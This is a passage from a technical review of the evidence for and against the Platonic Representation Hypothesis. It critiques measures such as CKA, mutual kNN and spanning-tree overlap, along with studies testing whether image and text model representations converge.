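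The correction matters for anyone who uses CKA to compare models of different sizes, but it barely weakens the 2024 evidence. Huh and colleagues had already set CKA aside because it showed only a weak trend. They considered it too strict because it also measures how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Their main result used mutual kNN, which calibration barely affects.

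The drop in correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 also does not show that overall similarity has stopped growing. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, so a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a moderate trend or with none. All 204 pairs were more alike than shuffled pairs by both CKA and mutual kNN, so the similarity itself is real.

### Agreement on neighbours and on distances

Gröger and colleagues make a further claim, that the models agree on *which* objects are close but not on *how* close they are. Their evidence is a version of CKA that replaces the dot product of two vectors with

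exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

When σ is small, only very close objects count as similar. At σ = 0.1, the raw scores were near 1, but for most model pairs they were no better than the scores of shuffled pairs.

This test may be too narrow to detect anything. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine between a Wikipedia image and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.80 in DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. For vectors of length 1, that is a squared distance of 0.40, which the formula converts to a similarity of exp(−20), or about two billionths. Because even the nearest neighbour's similarity is close to zero, the tables contain little except each object's similarity to itself, and shuffling the captions changes almost nothing. At σ = 0.5 and above, the agreement was significant, although it levelled off as the language models improved.

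*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Mutual kNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so if only one keeps its trend, either difference could be the reason. The paper introduces two measures to fill the gaps, a global one that ignores distances and a way to add distances to both.

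### Comparing spanning trees

The global measure uses minimum spanning trees. A spanning tree links all n objects into one connected network with n − 1 links and no loops, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. To build it, one goes through all pairs of objects from the closest to the most distant and links each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees:

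tree overlap = (number of shared links) / (n − 1)

For shuffled captions, the expected overlap is 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,024 objects.

The five-word example shows what this measure ignores. *Bank* moves from the river words in space A to the money words in space B, but the minimum spanning trees are identical:

| Link | Cosine in A | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|
| river–lake | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| money–loan | 0.98 | 0.98 |
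| lake–bank | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| bank–loan | 0.59 | 0.98 |

*Bank* joins the two groups in both spaces, and only the lengths of its links change. The tree overlap is therefore 1, even though *bank* has lost its two nearest neighbours.

On the same 204 model pairs, You and colleagues found that tree overlap, like mutual kNN, generally rises with model size, and that every pair scored above the shuffled baseline. Tree overlap and mutual kNN had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They conclude that agreement on which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure of the whole space.

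The trees are less global than this suggests. An object's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the minimum spanning tree, because it is the shortest way to connect that object to anything else. These links make up at least half of the tree. Much of tree overlap is therefore neighbour overlap with k = 1, so it should correlate highly with mutual kNN. A better test of global structure would count only the links that join separate clusters, such as *bank*–*loan* in space A.

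### How closely distances have to match

To bring distances in, You and colleagues give each shared neighbour or shared link a weight between 0 and 1. They first divide all distances in a space by a typical large distance, the 90th percentile. If the two models then put a pair of objects at distances D₁ and D₂, the weight is

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold in calibration. A small τ demands a close match. For distances of 0.50 and 0.55, a difference of 10%, the logarithms differ by 0.095. The table gives the weight of such a pair, the share of the average calibrated score that remained at each tolerance, and the number of model pairs that still beat the shuffled baseline:

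| Tolerance | Weight for 0.50 and 0.55 | Mutual kNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining | Significant pairs, mutual kNN | Significant pairs, tree overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 1 | 100% | 100% | 204 | 204 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
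| 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 183 | 82 |

Local and global scores fall together until the tolerance becomes very small. You et al. take this as evidence that the important contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global.

Most of the fall comes from how the weight is defined. At a tolerance of 0.01, a 0.7% difference between two distances halves their weight. At 0.0001, a 0.007% difference halves it, and no one would expect an image model and a text model to match that closely.

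The mutual kNN column in fact contains little more than one piece of information. If the gaps between the logarithms followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.16, the share remaining would be

τ / (τ + 0.16)

This gives 86%, 38%, 5.9%, 0.6% and 0.06%, close to the reported figures at every tolerance. So the two models' distances to a shared neighbour typically differ by around 16%, and the same difference lowers the figure more when the tolerance is smaller.

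Whether 16% is a large difference depends on what it is compared with. Two vision models might also differ by 10 or 15%, which would make the image–text figure unremarkable. But distances to near neighbours tend to be similar, so even unrelated distances might not differ by much more than 16%. Repeating the calculation for two vision models and for randomly paired neighbour distances would show whether 16% is large.

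### Does agreement on distances grow with model size?

A smaller tolerance must lower the scores, so You et al. also test whether the trend weakens. Within each family of models, they calculate the rank correlation between model size and calibrated score, which would not change if all scores shrank by the same factor.

| Model that grows | Measure | No distance requirement | Tolerance 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
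|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Mutual kNN | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language | Tree overlap | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision | Mutual kNN | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision | Tree overlap | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

The fall from a tolerance of 1 to 0.0001 is statistically significant in all four rows, but the last column is an unreliable guide to the trend. With a mutual kNN of 0.15, two models share about 1,500 neighbours over the 1,024 objects. If 0.08% of the score remains, their weights add up to little more than 1. One or two accidental matches can then determine which model ranks higher, and that noise would weaken the correlation even if the underlying trend were unchanged.

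The column for 0.1 is more informative because over a third of the score remains. In that column, the trend for language models falls from 0.91 to 0.38, but the trend for vision models falls only from 0.76 to 0.71. Larger vision models therefore come closer to language models even when distances count, as long as a 10% mismatch still gets partial credit. Larger language models share more neighbours with vision models, but the distances to those neighbours seem to match less well, which cancels much of the gain.

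You et al. got similar results when they used cosines instead of distances, when they measured distances in a way that adapts to the local shape of the data, and when they compared video with text. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one definition of distance. But all these checks use the same series of tolerances, so they share its weakness at strict tolerances.

The mismatch could also arise because one model stretches distances unevenly. If every distance in the second space were the square root of the distance in the first, all neighbour lists and spanning trees would be identical, but a distance of 0.25 in the first space would be 0.50 in the second. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) with a rank correlation is unaffected by such stretching. Koepke and colleagues used it on ImageNet photographs with long captions, and image–text agreement was only 51 to 58% as high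 as agreement between vision models. Uneven stretching therefore can't explain the whole mismatch.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) suggests the opposite. It fits a Procrustes rotation between language and vision models and reports that they approximately agree once rotated. A rotation preserves distances, so a good fit would mean the distances roughly match too. But the study compares the models in a space built from their derivatives instead of using their ordinary vectors, so both findings could be correct.

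### Larger collections

Koepke and colleagues question whether mutual kNN was a local measure in these studies, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the collection. If a collection has few pictures of cars, a car's nearest neighbours will be the same few cars in both models because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbours in the vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model might be captions that name the same make.

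To test this, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections:

| Collection searched | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs from the web | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million, so a larger collection doesn't eliminate agreement by itself. Image–text agreement remained stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection. With one million pairs and k = 10, the gap between stronger and weaker language models also narrowed and the trend disappeared, but the trend returned when k was 1% of the collection.

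Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but not fine detail. They argue that the neighbour agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is actually agreement on categories. This is a strong objection to the word "local", though an agreement score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance among 15 million objects.

The comparison with same-kind pairs is also flawed because two language models receive the same caption, whereas a vision model receives an image containing much that a short caption omits. The low score between vision and language models could reflect this missing information, as Huh and colleagues would predict, instead of a different way of organising information. To address this, Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length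 but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models.

The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. Image–text agreement reached 83 to 92% of the level for vision models by CKA, and 51 to 58% by rank correlation. Koepke and colleagues attribute this difference to CKA's emphasis on the few directions in which the vectors vary most, where broad categories dominate. But when they calculated rank correlation separately within each category, it reached 77 to 85%. If the disagreement were mainly about fine detail, one would expect the figure within categories to be lower than the figure for the whole set, not higher.

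Mutual kNN is also limited when one image has several captions, because a caption's nearest neighbour may be another caption of the same image, while the image's nearest neighbour is a different image. Adding captions or images in this way lowered the score, even after the researchers adjusted it to accept any caption of the right image. A low score can therefore reflect how the dataset was built.

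### Newer language models

The hypothesis also predicts that agreement will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, and the newest ones did not follow the line that fitted the 2024 models. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old line predicted the new models' scores worse than a simple average would have. On two older measures of language ability, the trend partly continued.

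Herbst and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, are to blame. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several collections and correlated the agreement with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| CC3M (short, machine-written) | 0.26 |
| DOCCI (long, written by people) | 0.66 |
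| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |

Calibration didn't change the result for the full DOCCI captions. Since the shortened captions did nearly as well, accuracy and relevance may matter more than length. But with only 21 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and from 0.03 to 0.74 for Wikipedia, so the difference between captions is uncertain. The 21 models also include older families, so a positive correlation over the whole set is compatible with a plateau among the newest models.

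The trend also depends on the ability tested. On DOCCI, agreement with the vision model correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on science questions but did not correlate significantly with accuracy in school mathematics. That makes sense if images and text share facts about the visible world but not methods of calculation.

Size may not be the main driver of agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text encoder with 109 million parameters that agrees with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size do. The encoder learned by predicting representations instead of the next word. The rise in agreement between ordinary language models and vision models could therefore be a slow by-product of training that a different objective achieves with far fewer parameters.

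The competing claims are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Gröger et al. showed that raw CKA can't establish convergence between models of different sizes, and no later study contradicts this. Huh et al. were right that better language models share more neighbours with vision models, at least in collections of about a thousand objects and for models up to 2024. You et al. showed that for language models this trend weakens once distances are taken into account, but not that it is confined to relations in general. The results from large collections are the biggest problem for the original hypothesis, because one shared model of reality should also produce the same close neighbours.

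### Which images and captions agree

All these results are averages over objects, so a rise does not show which objects are converging. Suppose every image in a collection shares one of its ten neighbours with its caption, for a score of 0.10. The average rises to 0.16 if six in ten images each gain one shared neighbour, or if one in ten goes from one shared neighbour to seven, with the rest unchanged. The first case would suggest general convergence, while the second might mean that newer language models had learned about one subject, such as birds or aircraft.

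The per-object scores behind mutual kNN could distinguish these cases. Koepke and colleagues looked at individual examples and found that the remaining matches in the collections of one million and 15 million were mostly near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. Some of the remaining agreement is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts.

A single object's score is too coarse to interpret without a baseline. With k = 10 and 1,024 objects, shuffling the captions would leave about 96 objects with at least one shared neighbour, about four with at least two, and usually none with three. An object with three shared neighbours is therefore very unlikely to be a chance match. A score of zero is much weaker evidence of disagreement. If each neighbour of every image independently had a 16% chance of being shared, about 17% of the images would still share none.

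Averaging an image's score over several vision models would reduce this noise. Saha and colleagues do something similar, averaging over model pairs to score images within one shared space. Repeating the calculation for language models of increasing capability would show which images gain shared neighbours.
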